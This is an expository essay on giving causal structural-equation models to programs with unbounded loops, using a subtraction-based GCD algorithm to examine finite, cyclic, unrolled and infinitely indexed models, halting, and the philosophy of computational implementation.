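# Causal models of programs with unbounded loops and data-dependent halting

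## Background: loops, structural equations and the question of implementation

A causal model represents a system as a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the values of others. Researchers in economics, medicine, philosophy and computer science use such models to work out what would happen if somebody changed one part of a system and left the rest alone. The modeller usually chooses a finite set of variables in advance. But many programs repeat a step until their data meet some condition, so the number of steps varies with the input, and often no single limit holds for all inputs. Logicians, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several ways to give such programs causal models, which differ over what counts as a variable and what it means to intervene on one. These differences bear on an old question in the philosophy of mind and computing: what must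 be true of a physical thing for it to run a particular program.

### A program with a loop

A short program for finding a greatest common divisor has the feature in question. Its inputs, a and b, are positive integers.

```
while a ≠ b:
    if a > b:  a := a − b
    else:      b := b − a
return a
```

While a differs from b, the program subtracts the smaller number from the larger. When they are equal, it returns a. This is a form of Euclid's algorithm, and it works because subtraction does not change the common divisors. Any number that divides both a and b also divides a − b, and any number that divides both a − b and b also divides a. Once the two values are equal, that value is the greatest common divisor of both the current pair and the original inputs.

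On the input (3,2) the run goes like this:

| Iterations so far | a | b | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | a is larger, so a becomes 3 − 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | b is larger, so b becomes 2 − 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | a equals b, so the program returns 1 |

From (12,8) the program passes through (4,8) to (4,4) and returns 4, again after two iterations. On (n,1) each iteration subtracts 1 from a until a reaches 1, so the program takes n − 1 iterations, which is four for (5,1) and 999,999 for (1,000,000, 1). On (1,000,000, 500,000) it takes only one. The program has data-dependent halting, meaning that the input, or a value computed from it, determines how many times the loop repeats and whether it stops.

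For positive inputs, the program always stops. Each iteration lowers the sum a + b by at least 1, and both numbers stay positive, so the sum never falls below 2. A run from (a,b) therefore takes at most a + b − 2 iterations, and inputs of the form (n,1) take exactly that many. The argument fails when an input is zero. On (3,0), the program subtracts 0 from 3, which leaves both numbers unchanged, so it repeats forever.

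### Structural equation models

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) sets out the standard format for causal models. A structural equation model has a finite set of variables, each with a finite range of possible values. Some variables are exogenous, meaning that factors outside the model determine them. The others are endogenous, and each endogenous variable X has a function F_X that computes its value from the values of the other variables. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. A solution in that context assigns a value to every variable so that the values agree with the context and satisfy all the equations.

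Take a shop that charges 2 pounds for each item and 1 pound an item for postage. Let N, the number of items in an order, be exogenous, with values from 0 to 5. Let P be the price of the goods and T the total bill, with these equations:

P = 2N  
T = P + N

In the context N = 3 the only solution has P = 6 and T = 9.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant. Suppose a clerk overrides the till and enters 10 as the price of the goods. P = 10 replaces P = 2N, the equation for T stays the same, and N is still 3, so the total is 13. Halpern and his co-authors call the altered model a counterfactual model, and a counterfactual is a claim about its solution in the original context, such as "had the clerk charged 10 for the goods, the bill would have been 13". If we instead learn that the price was 10 without any intervention, the original equations still hold, and they imply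 five items and a bill of 15. Under the intervention, P no longer depends on N, so the new price carries no information about the number of items. Intervening on a variable also leaves its causes unchanged, so if the clerk sets the total to 0, the price of the goods remains 6.

All this relies on the model having one solution. A model is acyclic if no variable depends on itself, directly or through others. An acyclic model with finitely many variables has exactly one solution in every context, because its endogenous variables can be solved one at a time in a suitable order. To find such an order, we can start from any endogenous variable and keep moving to another endogenous variable that the current one depends on. This must stop, because there are finitely many variables and returning to one would form a cycle. The last variable reached depends on the context alone, so it goes first in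 the order. We can then repeat the search among the remaining variables, ignoring dependence on those already placed, until none are left. *Heads or Tails* (2025) uses such an ordering to write each equation as a function of only the exogenous variables and earlier entries.

The context determines the first value on the list, and each later value follows from the context and the values before it. The resulting assignment satisfies every equation. It is the only one that does, because any solution in the same context must match it at the first variable, then at the second, and so on down the list. An intervention replaces an equation with a constant, which adds no dependencies, so the altered model also has exactly one solution in each context. Every what-if question about a finite acyclic model therefore has exactly one answer.

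Models with cycles don't have that guarantee. Let P and Q now be binary variables. The equations P = Q and Q = P have two solutions, both 0 or both 1. The equations P = Q and Q = 1 − P have none. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) drops the requirement of acyclicity and adds that an intervention can change whether a model has a solution. The pair P = Q and Q = 1 − P is an example, because setting P to 1 replaces the equation P = Q and makes Q equal 0.

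A computation of fixed size fits easily into an acyclic model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a circuit with four binary inputs, A₁ to A₄. Gate B₁ outputs 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄, and C does the same for B₁ and B₂. When all the inputs are 0, B₁, B₂ and C are all 1. An intervention that sets B₂ to 0 changes C to 0, although the inputs stay the same. Solving a model like this amounts to running the computation forward, and this circuit needs only seven variables to cover every possible run.

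### Loops, Turing machines and halting

A while-loop consists of a test and a body. If the test is true, the computer executes the body once, which makes one iteration, and then tests again. If the test is false, the computer moves on to whatever follows the loop. A programmer who wants exactly ten repetitions can write the body out ten times. The while-loop is for cases where the programmer does not know the number beforehand, as with the subtraction program. The computer overwrites its variables as it runs, so the variable a may be 3 at one moment and 1 at the next. The philosopher Thomas Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, treats a program as something that starts with values for its variables and changes them until it halts. The values at that point are its output, and if it never halts, the output is undefined. He contrasts this with the standard format, which is declarative: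 "structural equations do not simulate; they describe."

The Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, is the usual mathematical model for programs of every kind. It has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. A finite table lists, for each combination of state and symbol, what to write on the square, which way to move and which state to enter next. A Turing machine could run the subtraction program by keeping a and b on the tape as two rows of strokes, three strokes and two strokes for the input (3,2), and erasing strokes from the longer row. The same table would work for every pair of inputs, though larger inputs would need more tape and more steps. Other logicians of the 1930s defined computation quite differently, but their definitions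 turned out to cover the same functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010), the logicians took this agreement as evidence that they had found the right notion. Turing also showed that a single universal machine can do the work of any other machine if it has that machine's table on its tape.

A machine halts when it reaches a state in which it has nothing left to do. A program that never halts may or may not repeat its states. On (3,0), the subtraction program returns to the same state again and again, and an observer could notice the repetition. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, describe a program that does not repeat. It searches for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and prints a digit for each new pair. Nobody knows whether there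 are infinitely many pairs. If there are not, the program will eventually print its last digit and then search ever larger numbers forever, without repeating a state.

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. It is undecidable, meaning that no program gives the right answer in every case. To prove this, suppose there is a program H that takes a program p and an input x, always halts, and returns yes if p halts on x and no if it does not. Because a program is a piece of text, it can also be an input. Let q be a program that takes a program p, runs H on p with p itself as the input, and then loops forever if H returns yes or halts if H returns no. Suppose q runs on its own text. If q halts, then H returns yes, so q loops forever. If q does not halt, then H returns no, so q halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

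The result rules out a single method that decides halting for all programs, but we can still prove that a particular program halts. For example, the subtraction program halts on positive inputs because each subtraction reduces the sum a + b. Running a program can also show that it halts, but if it is still running, the wait so far may not tell us whether it ever will.

Textbooks commonly credit Turing's 1936 paper with proving that the halting problem is undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu find that the paper contains neither the problem nor the self-referential proof, nor even the word "halt", since Turing designed his machines to print digits forever. He did prove that other questions are undecidable, including whether a program will ever print a given symbol, which is equivalent in difficulty to the halting problem. The familiar proof appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and the name "halting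 problem" appears in Martin Davis's 1958 textbook. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

### The question of implementation

Turing machines and programs are mathematical objects, and the problem of computational implementation is to say what relation must hold between a computation and a physical system, such as a laptop or a brain, for the system to carry out the computation. An early answer, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, requires only a mapping under which the system's states correspond to the computation's states and follow one another in the right order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with this answer using a rock that warms in the morning sun through four successive temperatures. If the first and third temperatures stand for 0 and the second and fourth for 1, the rock passes through 0, 1, 0, 1, the same sequence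 that a NOT gate produces when its output feeds back into its input. Putnam himself later argued, as did John Searle, that such mappings are so easy to find that every physical system implements every computation.

A common repair is to require that each physical state cause the next. The rock then no longer counts as implementing the computation, because the sun, not the previous temperature, causes each temperature. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, holds that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Scheutz (2001), in *Computational versus Causal Complexity*, also defends a formal definition of implementation, but one on which computational and causal complexity can differ. Geiger, Harding and Icard list Peter Godfrey-Smith as a third philosopher who takes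 implementation to be the mirroring of causal structure.

Not everyone agrees that computational explanation is causal. According to Geiger and colleagues, Gualtiero Piccinini, who has explained physical computation in terms of mechanisms, explicitly denies it. Anna-Mari Rusanen and Otto Lappi deny it because they think computational explanations track formal dependencies. *Limitative computational explanations* (2023) argues that neither mechanisms nor interventions can account for explanations of why certain problems have no computational solution. The undecidability of the halting problem seems to be a good example, since no rearrangement of a machine's parts would make the problem solvable. But this objection is strongest against a causal account of what no machine can do, and much weaker against a causal explanation of why a particular device, given 3 and 2, went through (1,2) on its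 way to 1.

On the causal view, a computation needs its own causal model before anyone can compare it with a physical system. Geiger and colleagues explicitly require this of any computation used in an explanation. For simplicity, they also assume that the model is acyclic, noting that one can sometimes unravel a cyclic system through time. Chalmers works out how to describe a Turing machine in a form that suits his account. For Pascal programs, which routinely use while-loops, he says only that the details are more complex and the principles are the same.

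## What a finite set of equations can and cannot represent

A structural equation model has a fixed number of variables, but it can still represent some aspects of a program with a while-loop, which has no fixed number of steps. For example, a model with exogenous variables a and b, a result variable R and the single equation R = gcd(a,b), where gcd is the greatest common divisor, gives the subtraction program's output for every pair of positive integers. A finite model can also describe individual iterations. The run on (12,8) passes through only three states, and a model can have variables for all three.

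In the format that Halpern and colleagues set out, each variable also has a finite range. That excludes the subtraction program, because a and b can be any positive integers. The obstacle is minor, since *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) allows finitely many variables to take values in infinite sets such as the real numbers. The interesting question is what a model with finitely many variables can do when each ranges over all the integers. The calculations on the subtraction program below are new and need only the definitions, while the general theorems come from the works cited beside them.

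### The counting argument

The accurate version of the claim rests on three premises:

1. To represent a loop, a model needs a separate variable for the program's state after each iteration, and an intervention must be able to set that variable alone.
2. The run on (n,1) passes through n different states, from (n,1) down to (1,1).
3. A finite model has some fixed number of variables, m.

The run on (m + 1, 1) therefore has more states than the model has variables. Each run has a finite model that represents it, but no finite model represents every run.

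The last two premises hold by arithmetic and definition, so any dispute must be about the demand for separate variables. We demand them because we can ask what would happen if somebody changed a value partway through a run. On (12,8), the state after one iteration is (4,8). If somebody then changes a from 4 to 6 and lets the run continue, the program passes through (6,8), (6,2) and (4,2) to (2,2) and returns 2 instead of 4. The obvious way to express this one-time change is to replace the equation for A_1, the variable for a after one iteration. A_1 has to be distinct from A_0 because an intervention leaves a variable's causes unchanged, and from A_2 because A_2 responds to the change. Icard writes a loop this way when he describes a race between a tortoise and a hare. Each animal's position at each time step is a variable, and he asks whether the hare would have caught up if it had not jumped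 forward at time 1.

Setting a variable at a single moment is one way to intervene on a changing system. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* also mentions fixing the variable's whole course over time or holding it constant throughout, and adopts the latter for its own theory. A modeller who cares only about some of these interventions may not need a separate variable for each point in time.

### One equation for the whole loop

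The equation R = gcd(a,b) leaves out the loop and keeps its result. Bongers and colleagues show that if a group of variables has exactly one output for every input from the rest of the model, a modeller can replace the group with a function, and every intervention on the remaining variables will have the same effect as before. If we start from a model that has a variable for each state of a run and remove those variables in this way, we are left with R = gcd(a,b). The short model is therefore a correct summary of the long one. The only questions we cannot answer with it are those about the removed variables, such as what happens if a is changed from 4 to 6 after one iteration.

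The summary R = gcd(a,b) also fits other programs equally well. In *Arithmetic Complexity*, van den Dries and Moschovakis describe the binary algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which halves even numbers instead of always subtracting. On (12,8) it halves both numbers twice to get (3,2), recording the two factors of 2 it has taken out. It then halves the 2 to get (3,1). Both numbers are now odd, so it replaces the 3 with half the difference, which gives (1,1). The result is 1 multiplied by the two factors of 2, or 4. The subtraction program reaches the same 4 through (4,8). A model consisting only of R = gcd(a,b) therefore cannot help determine which of the two programs a device runs.

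### One variable for the whole history

A modeller can keep all the intermediate states in one variable. Let H be the list of states in the run, and let R be the first number in the last pair of H. On input (12,8), H is the list (12,8), (4,8), (4,4). The model has only four variables, although H can be arbitrarily long.

An intervention on H replaces the whole list, so to change a from 4 to 6 in the second entry we must supply a complete new list. If we alter only that entry, H becomes (12,8), (6,8), (4,4), and the model returns 4, whereas the program would return 2. If we supply the list the program would produce, which is (12,8), (6,8), (6,2), (4,2), (2,2), the model returns 2. But then we have run the loop ourselves from the second state onwards, and the model only reads off the last entry.

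A cleverer version of the model shows that the first premise needs careful wording. It adds a variable J, normally empty, that holds a list of instructions such as "after iteration 1, set a to 6". It defines H as the list of states that results from running the program on a and b while following the instructions in J. This model has five variables, and it correctly answers every question about one-time settings, on every pair of positive integers, provided the altered run halts. So we cannot justify requiring separate variables by saying that a finite model would otherwise give wrong answers.

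An objection to the model is that it represents very little causal structure. Its equations specify that H depends on a, b and J, but not how one state depends on another. The function for H has to contain a complete interpreter for the program, including the program's response to every kind of interference. An intervention in this model replaces the value of J, not the state it is supposed to change. Someone who accepts these limits can reject the first premise, but there is good reason to keep it if the model's variables are meant to correspond to things a person could alter in a running machine.

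### Unrolling to a fixed bound

We can also write out the loop body N times and give each copy its own variables. A_0 and B_0 are the inputs, and for each t from 0 to N − 1 the equations are:

A_{t+1} = A_t − B_t if A_t > B_t, and otherwise A_t  
B_{t+1} = B_t − A_t if B_t > A_t, and otherwise B_t

The result is R = A_N. Once the two numbers are equal they stay equal, so if a run ends early, the remaining copies leave its answer unchanged.

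This model correctly represents interventions on single steps. With N = 4 and the input (12,8), replacing the equation for A_1 with A_1 = 6 gives 6, 4 and 2 for A_2, A_3 and A_4, as in the program. Each iteration lowers the larger of the two numbers by at least 1, so M − 1 copies are enough to give the right output for every pair of numbers up to M, and four copies cover all pairs up to 5. On (6,1), however, four copies only reduce a from 6 to 2, so the model returns 2 instead of 1. A fifth copy fixes this case, but the model then fails on (7,1).

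Even if all inputs are small, an intervention can make a run exceed the bound. On (2,1) the program needs only one iteration. If we set a to 9 after that iteration, the program needs eight more and returns 1, but the model with four copies can run only three more and returns 6. So a bound has to cover the values that interventions may set as well as the inputs. The program itself does not supply such a bound, though a physical device with limited memory may.

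### Cyclic equations

Instead of making copies, we can drop the step numbers altogether and let each variable depend on itself:

a = a − b if a > b, and otherwise a  
b = b − a if b > a, and otherwise b

A solution of these equations is a state that the loop body leaves unchanged. For positive integers, a − b never equals a, so a and b must be equal, and the solutions are (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and so on. Every run ends in one of these pairs, but the equations don't determine which, because the inputs do not appear in them. If a is held fixed at 5, the equation for b still has five solutions, the integers from 1 to 5, whereas the program, if b starts at 12, subtracts 5 twice and leaves b at 2.

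The earlier pair P = Q and Q = P was ambiguous in the same way, and Bongers and colleagues show that including an outside value in the equations does not always remove the ambiguity. If e comes from outside the model, the equations x = y − y² + e² and y = x have two solutions, x = y = |e| and x = y = −|e|. Without the term −y², they have no solution unless e is 0.

Scientists have often interpreted cyclic equations as describing the equilibrium that a process reaches. Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, accept that this may be a sound causal reading, but they warn that it relies on treating equations as descriptions, and that a step-by-step process that generates the data cannot always reproduce it. On this point they cite Lauritzen and Richardson (2002), who warn in *Chain graph models and their causal interpretations* that several plausible interpretations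 of chain graphs, which generalise both directed acyclic graphs and undirected graphs, are wrong. In a comment on that paper, the statistician Peter Green identifies the central issue as how replacing a value in the generating process relates to conditioning in the equilibrium distribution, that is, to merely learning the value. Poole and Crowley (2013) study cyclic models with discrete variables and find that the equilibrium can depend on the order in which the process updates them. The order does not affect the equilibrium of the subtraction program, because every update leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged, but the starting values do.

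*Beyond Structural Causal Models* studies a chemical system with the same feature. An enzyme binds to another molecule and later releases it, so the total of free and bound enzyme never changes, and the final concentrations depend on the starting amounts. The paper proves that no structural equation model whose endogenous variables are the four final concentrations can capture both this dependence and the effects of interventions. In the proof, fixing any three of the concentrations by intervention determines the equation for the fourth, and the four resulting equations have more than one solution.

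The same strategy works on the subtraction program. Now a and b stand for the values at which the program variables settle, and the inputs A_0 and B_0 are exogenous. If a is held fixed at v, the program subtracts v from b until b is no larger than v. After that nothing changes, even if the program never halts. If b starts at 8, it settles at 2 when v is 3 and at 4 when v is 4. In general, b settles at s(B_0, v), the number from 1 to v that differs from B_0 by a multiple of v. To be correct for every v, the equation for b must be b = s(B_0, a) or something with the same solutions. By the same argument with b held fixed, the equation for a must be a = s(A_0, b) or something with the same solutions.

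Without interventions, both equations must hold at once. Since s(B_0, a) is never larger than a, and s(A_0, b) is never larger than b, a and b must equal a common value d. The equation d = s(A_0, d) holds exactly when d divides A_0, and likewise d must divide B_0. The solutions are therefore all the pairs (d, d) in which d is a common divisor of the inputs. For (12, 8) they are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4). The equations now contain the inputs and give the right answer whenever we hold one variable fixed, but they cannot single out the greatest common divisor. No other choice of equations would do better, because the interventions determine the equations.

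Two published extensions of the format can repair this. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* adds constraints that involve several variables at once and hold only under certain interventions. Here we could require gcd(a,b) to equal gcd(A_0,B_0) as long as nobody intervenes on a or b. *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (Forré and Mooij, 2019) instead gives every cycle its own function, which computes all the variables in the cycle from the variables outside it. This function must agree with the functions for smaller parts of the cycle. For the subtraction program, the function for a and b together sets both to the greatest common divisor of the inputs. It agrees with the single-variable functions, which are the ones with s, because s(A_0, d) = d whenever d divides A_0. If we hold a fixed, the paper's rule is to delete every function for a cycle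 that includes a, which leaves b = s(B_0, a).

That finite model is correct on all positive inputs and also when someone holds either variable fixed. It cannot represent one-time settings because it has no variable for the state after a particular iteration. It also works only because the modeller supplied the greatest common divisor as a ready-made function.

### Equations limited to the loop body's own operations

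Apart from the unrolled model, every finite model that gives the right output has a function that computes the loop's entire result. Suppose we forbid such functions and limit each equation to constants and the operations in the loop body: adding or subtracting two numbers, comparing two numbers, or choosing between two values according to a comparison. Then a finite acyclic model cannot give the right output, even if we drop the requirement for separate variables.

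On the inputs (n, n + 6), every variable in the model, including R, is linear in n for all large enough n, meaning that it equals pn + q for some fixed integers p and q. This can be shown by taking the variables in causal order. The inputs are linear, and sums and differences of linear expressions are linear. Two linear expressions are either always equal or equal for at most one n, so beyond some point a comparison between them always gives the same result. A case split then always takes the same branch, so its value is linear too. Because the model has finitely many variables, there is a point beyond which all of them are linear.

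By contrast, no linear expression gives the greatest common divisor of n and n + 6 for every n. Subtracting n from n + 6 does not change the common divisors, so gcd(n, n + 6) = gcd(n, 6). For n from 1 to 6 this gives 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 6, and then the same six values repeat forever. A constant is right for at most one n in three, and a linear expression that grows or falls with n soon leaves the range from 1 to 6. For example, on (100, 106), the unrolled model with four copies subtracts 100 from 106 and then subtracts 6 three times from 100, which leaves 82. For every larger n it returns n − 18.

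This proof would no longer work if the equations could also take remainders after division by fixed numbers, since an equation could then look up gcd(n, 6) from the remainder of n after division by 6. Van den Dries and Moschovakis cover this case. They consider finite expressions built from addition, subtraction, comparison, case splits and division, rounded down, by whole numbers up to some limit D. An expression's depth is the number of operations nested inside one another, not counting equality tests and case splits. For any N, imitating the binary algorithm gives an expression of depth at most 4 log₂ N that computes the greatest common divisor of any two numbers up to N. But for arbitrarily large N, any expression that can even tell whether two numbers up to N have a common divisor above 1 must have depth greater than a fixed multiple of log₂ N. This multiple is 1/12 if the only division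 allowed is by 2. So no single expression works for all inputs.

The proof compares two pairs of inputs. The first pair, a and a² + 1, has no common divisor above 1. The second pair is the first with both numbers multiplied by a suitable number k, so it has the common divisor k. Every number a shallow expression can compute from the first pair is a combination of 1, a and a² + 1 with small coefficients, divided by a fixed number. Multiplying the inputs by k changes these numbers but not which of them is larger, or any other fact on which the expression's choices depend. The expression therefore gives the same answer for both pairs, so it is wrong about whether one of them has a common divisor above 1.

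The result of van den Dries and Moschovakis also rules out cyclic models with the same simple equations. Suppose such a model has exactly one solution for each pair of positive inputs a and b, and R equals their greatest common divisor in that solution. Then r is the greatest common divisor of a and b exactly when some integer values of the other variables satisfy all the equations with R = r. This condition uses only addition, comparison, "there is an integer", "and", "or" and "not". By a theorem of Mojżesz Presburger, any function defined by such a condition follows one of finitely many linear formulas, chosen using only comparisons and tests for divisibility by fixed numbers. A single expression of the kind van den Dries and Moschovakis study could therefore compute the greatest common divisor, which contradicts their result.

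Finite models remain limited even with stronger operations. *Lower bounds for integer greatest common divisor computations* (Mansour, Schieber and Tiwari, 1988) studies computation trees, which are flowcharts without loops in which each step does one operation or comparison. If the steps can add, subtract, multiply, compare and divide exactly, the depth a tree needs to find the greatest common divisor grows in proportion to the number of binary digits in the inputs. *A Lower Bound for Integer Greatest Common Divisor Computations* (1991) also lets a tree take the remainder after division by a number it has computed, and proves that even then no finite tree can decide for all pairs of integers whether their greatest common divisor is 1.

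These results concern the greatest common divisor in particular, and they do not carry over to every loop. Consider this program, whose inputs are non-negative integers:

```
while b > 0:
    a := a + 1
    b := b − 1
return a
```

A program can compute a + b by running a loop b times, with no bound on b. A model with a separate variable for each state would need more than b variables, so no finite model of this kind works for every input. But a finite model can still give the correct output with the single equation R = a + b.

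### What the impossibility depends on

Whether a finite model can represent the subtraction program depends on which interventions the model must handle, how it must represent them, and how much computation a single equation may contain. If each state of a run must be a variable that we can set by replacing its equation, no finite model is enough, however powerful its equations are. If we only want the output, or the output when one program variable stays fixed, some finite models are correct for every positive input. These models all have an equation or function whose computation grows without limit as the inputs grow.

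The standard definitions of a causal model do not require its functions to be computable. Bongers and colleagues require only that the functions be measurable, a technical condition from probability theory that every function on the integers satisfies. So we can write a model with two exogenous variables, p for the text of a program and x for its input, and one endogenous variable K that equals 1 if p halts on x and 0 if it does not. The model is finite and acyclic, and it has exactly one solution in every context, but no program can compute K because the halting problem is undecidable. If this counts as a causal model of what programs do, then it is trivial to give a finite causal model of them.

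Ibeling and Icard exclude such cases from one of their classes of models by requiring that a Turing machine can compute the equations. This rules out K, but not R = gcd(a,b) or the history variable. To exclude those too, we have to limit each equation to a fixed amount of work, such as one execution of the loop body. For the subtraction program, a model that obeys this limit and is right on every positive input must have infinitely many equations. The obvious candidate has a variable for each step that any run could reach.

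## A variable for every possible step: equations over infinitely many variables

To remove the bound from the unrolled model, we give it the variables A_t and B_t for every natural number t. We also add a halting flag H_t, which is 1 if the loop's test finds the two values equal after t iterations and 0 if it does not. The values of a and b can be any whole numbers from 0 upwards, since an intervention can put a 0 where the program itself never would. For every t, the equations are:

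H_t = 1 if A_t = B_t, and otherwise 0  
A_{t+1} = A_t − B_t if H_t = 0 and A_t > B_t, and otherwise A_t  
B_{t+1} = B_t − A_t if H_t = 0 and A_t ≤ B_t, and otherwise B_t

On input (12,8), H_2 is 1, and the state (4,4) repeats at every later step. A single model now covers all inputs and all one-time settings, and each equation requires at most one test and one pass through the loop body.

Because the flag is a variable, we can also ask what happens if the test goes wrong. On the input (12,8), the program normally halts after two iterations with the values (4,4). If a fault sets H_2 to 0, the program instead takes the "else" branch and subtracts 4 from b, which leaves (4,0). It then subtracts 0 from 4 in every later iteration and never halts.

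Unrolling loops without a bound is a familiar technique. A control-flow graph has an arrow from each instruction to the instructions that may follow it, so a while-loop produces a cycle. *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs With User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops* (2025) unrolls this graph into one without cycles, because one of its proofs works only for acyclic graphs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses infinitely many step-indexed variables to model bubble sort, which sorts a list by swapping neighbouring items. It then merges these variables into a cyclic model in which any sorted list is a solution, much as any pair of equal numbers solves the equations a = b and b = a.

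### Acyclic equations with many solutions or none

The absence of cycles guarantees exactly one solution in a finite model, but not in a model with infinitely many variables. We can see this by trying to define the program's result. A programmer might define the result from step t onwards recursively, as A_t if the loop has stopped and otherwise as the result from step t + 1 onwards.

R_t = A_t if H_t = 1, and otherwise R_{t+1}

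The output is R_0. On (12,8), R_2 is 4, so R_1 and R_0 are also 4. On (3,0), the flag is never 1, so the equations become R_0 = R_1, R_1 = R_2 and so on forever. Setting every R_t to the same number solves these equations, and any number works, even though no variable depends on itself, directly or indirectly.

Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, use the same chain, X_1 = X_2, X_2 = X_3 and so on, with variables that can be 0 or 1, and it has two solutions. In a harder example, X_i is 3X_{i+1} + 1 if X_{i+1} is odd and half of X_{i+1} if it is even. If we set X_50 to 27, then X_49 is 82, X_48 is 41, and we can calculate every value down to X_1, but the variables after X_50 still have many solutions. They warn that it can be extremely difficult to work out what an intervention does in such a model.

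Other chains have no solution. Let C_t be the number of iterations still to come after step t:

C_t = 0 if H_t = 1, and otherwise C_{t+1} + 1

On (3,0), C_0 would have to be larger than C_1, C_1 larger than C_2, and so on, but natural numbers cannot keep falling forever.

Equations over infinitely many variables can lack a solution even when each variable has only two possible values. *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect* (Dyrkolbotn, Claude Fable 5.2 and Walicki, 2026) discusses Yablo's paradox, in which each sentence of an endless list amounts to "all later sentences are false". As equations, X_i is 1 exactly when every later X_j is 0. If some X_i is 1, then X_{i+1} and everything after it are 0, but then X_{i+1} should be 1. So every X_i must be 0, but then X_0 should be 1. The equations therefore have no solution, even though they contain no cycle. This depends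 on each equation referring to infinitely many variables. By a theorem of Richardson, cited in the paper, equations of this kind always have a solution if each refers to finitely many variables and no cycle has odd length. The theorem does not cover the chain of C_t, because those variables have infinitely many possible values.

We can fix the problem with the C_t by letting them take the value ∞, with ∞ + 1 = ∞. The equations then have exactly one solution on every input and after every intervention. On (3,0), every C_t is ∞. But if we write the same equations for an arbitrary program, C_0 is ∞ exactly when the program never halts, so no general method can compute the solution, even though it is unique and each equation is easy to compute.

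In each of these chains, finding one variable requires the next, and so on without end. A dependence relation with no such endless sequence is called well-founded. Peters and Halpern point out that well-founded dependence guarantees exactly one outcome. *Causal Abstraction* states that an acyclic model has a single solution, which is true of finite models and of step-by-step models like its bubble sort model, but not of the chain X_i = X_{i+1}. Well-foundedness is harder to achieve in continuous time, because there is always another moment between any two, so there is no next moment to calculate. A program avoids this problem because it has a first step, and each later step comes directly after another.

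### Time maps and computable equations

Ibeling and Icard require structural equation models with infinitely many variables to be well-founded by definition. Each model has a time map that assigns a natural number to every variable, and a variable's equation can use only variables with smaller numbers. In the subtraction model, A_t and B_t can have time 2t and H_t time 2t + 1. A chain like X_i = X_{i+1} has no time map, because the times would have to decrease forever.

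The time map serves the same purpose as the ordering of the variables in a finite acyclic model. Each variable has a finite time, so solving the equations in order of time eventually reaches it. The same time map works after an intervention, so the altered model also has exactly one solution.

In this theory, an intervention can set infinitely many variables at once. We need this to hold a program variable fixed, since holding the program variable a at 5 means setting A_0, A_1, A_2 and every later A_t to 5. *Causal Abstraction* and Ibeling and Icard's *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) allow interventions on only finitely many variables. Their definitions therefore let us set a program variable at one step of the step-indexed model, but not hold it fixed at every step.

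A model with a time map can still contain equations that no program can compute. Ibeling and Icard call a model computable if a single Turing machine can evaluate all its equations and another can compute its time map. The first machine receives a variable's name and a tape with the values of all the variables, and it must halt with the value the variable's equation gives. It must do so for every assignment a program could generate, including those that no run would produce.

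Their definition treats each variable as one square of a tape. A Turing machine's alphabet is normally finite, so a square cannot hold an arbitrary integer. A finer model solves this by using a variable for each tape square at each step of a Turing machine that runs the program. The contents of a square, including whether the head is there and in which state, depend only on that square and its two neighbours one step earlier. Using one square for each binary digit of A_t and B_t would not be enough, because a machine that has read finitely many digits can never confirm that two infinite sequences of digits agree, so it cannot compute H_t for every assignment. For readability, the rest of the discussion keeps the integer variables.

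The finer model also belongs to what Ibeling and Icard call the local subclass, in which each equation uses only variables from the immediately preceding time. The integer model does not, because A_{t+1} uses both H_t, from one time earlier, and A_t, from two times earlier. We can make it local by adding copies of A_t and B_t at time 2t + 1 and using those copies in the equations for the next step.

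Ibeling and Icard prove that in a local model, if X influences Y and their times differ by more than 1, then X influences some variable X′ that in turn influences Y. Here, X influences Y if there is some way of fixing other variables under which changing X changes Y. The proof uses two runs that differ only in the value given to X and produce different values of Y. The machine that computes Y halts in both runs, so it reads finitely many variables in total, and only those from the time just before Y matter. Replacing their values from the first run with those from the second, one at a time, must change Y at some point, and the variable whose replacement changes Y is X′. It therefore influences Y, and X influences it because its value differs between the runs.

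They also state that influence is transitive in local models: if X influences Z and Z influences Y, then X influences Y. This is correct for variables with two values, which they assume in the part of the paper about logic, but it can fail with three. Let X be 0, 1 or 2, let Z be the smaller of X and 1, and let Y be 1 if Z is 2 and otherwise 0. Changing X changes Z, and setting Z to 2 changes Y, but no change to X ever makes Z equal 2. In a program with integer variables, we therefore cannot infer that an early value affects the output just because a chain of influences connects them.

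### Why the result variable does not fit

The step-indexed model has no single variable for what the program returns, and adding one would take it out of Ibeling and Icard's computable class. The argument for this is new but uses only their definitions. Let R be the value of a at the first step whose flag is 1. Every A_t influences R. For a given t, set all flags before step t to 0 and set B_t to 6. If A_t is 6, the program stops there and R is 6. If A_t is 4, the program goes through (4,6) and (4,2) to (2,2), and R is 2. In a model with a time map, a variable always has a smaller time than the variables it influences. Since each A_t influences A_{t+1}, the times of the A_t increase without limit. The time of R would have to be a natural number larger than all of them, which is impossible.

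The equation R = gcd(A_0,B_0) would let R have time 1, but R would then not respond when somebody changes A_1.

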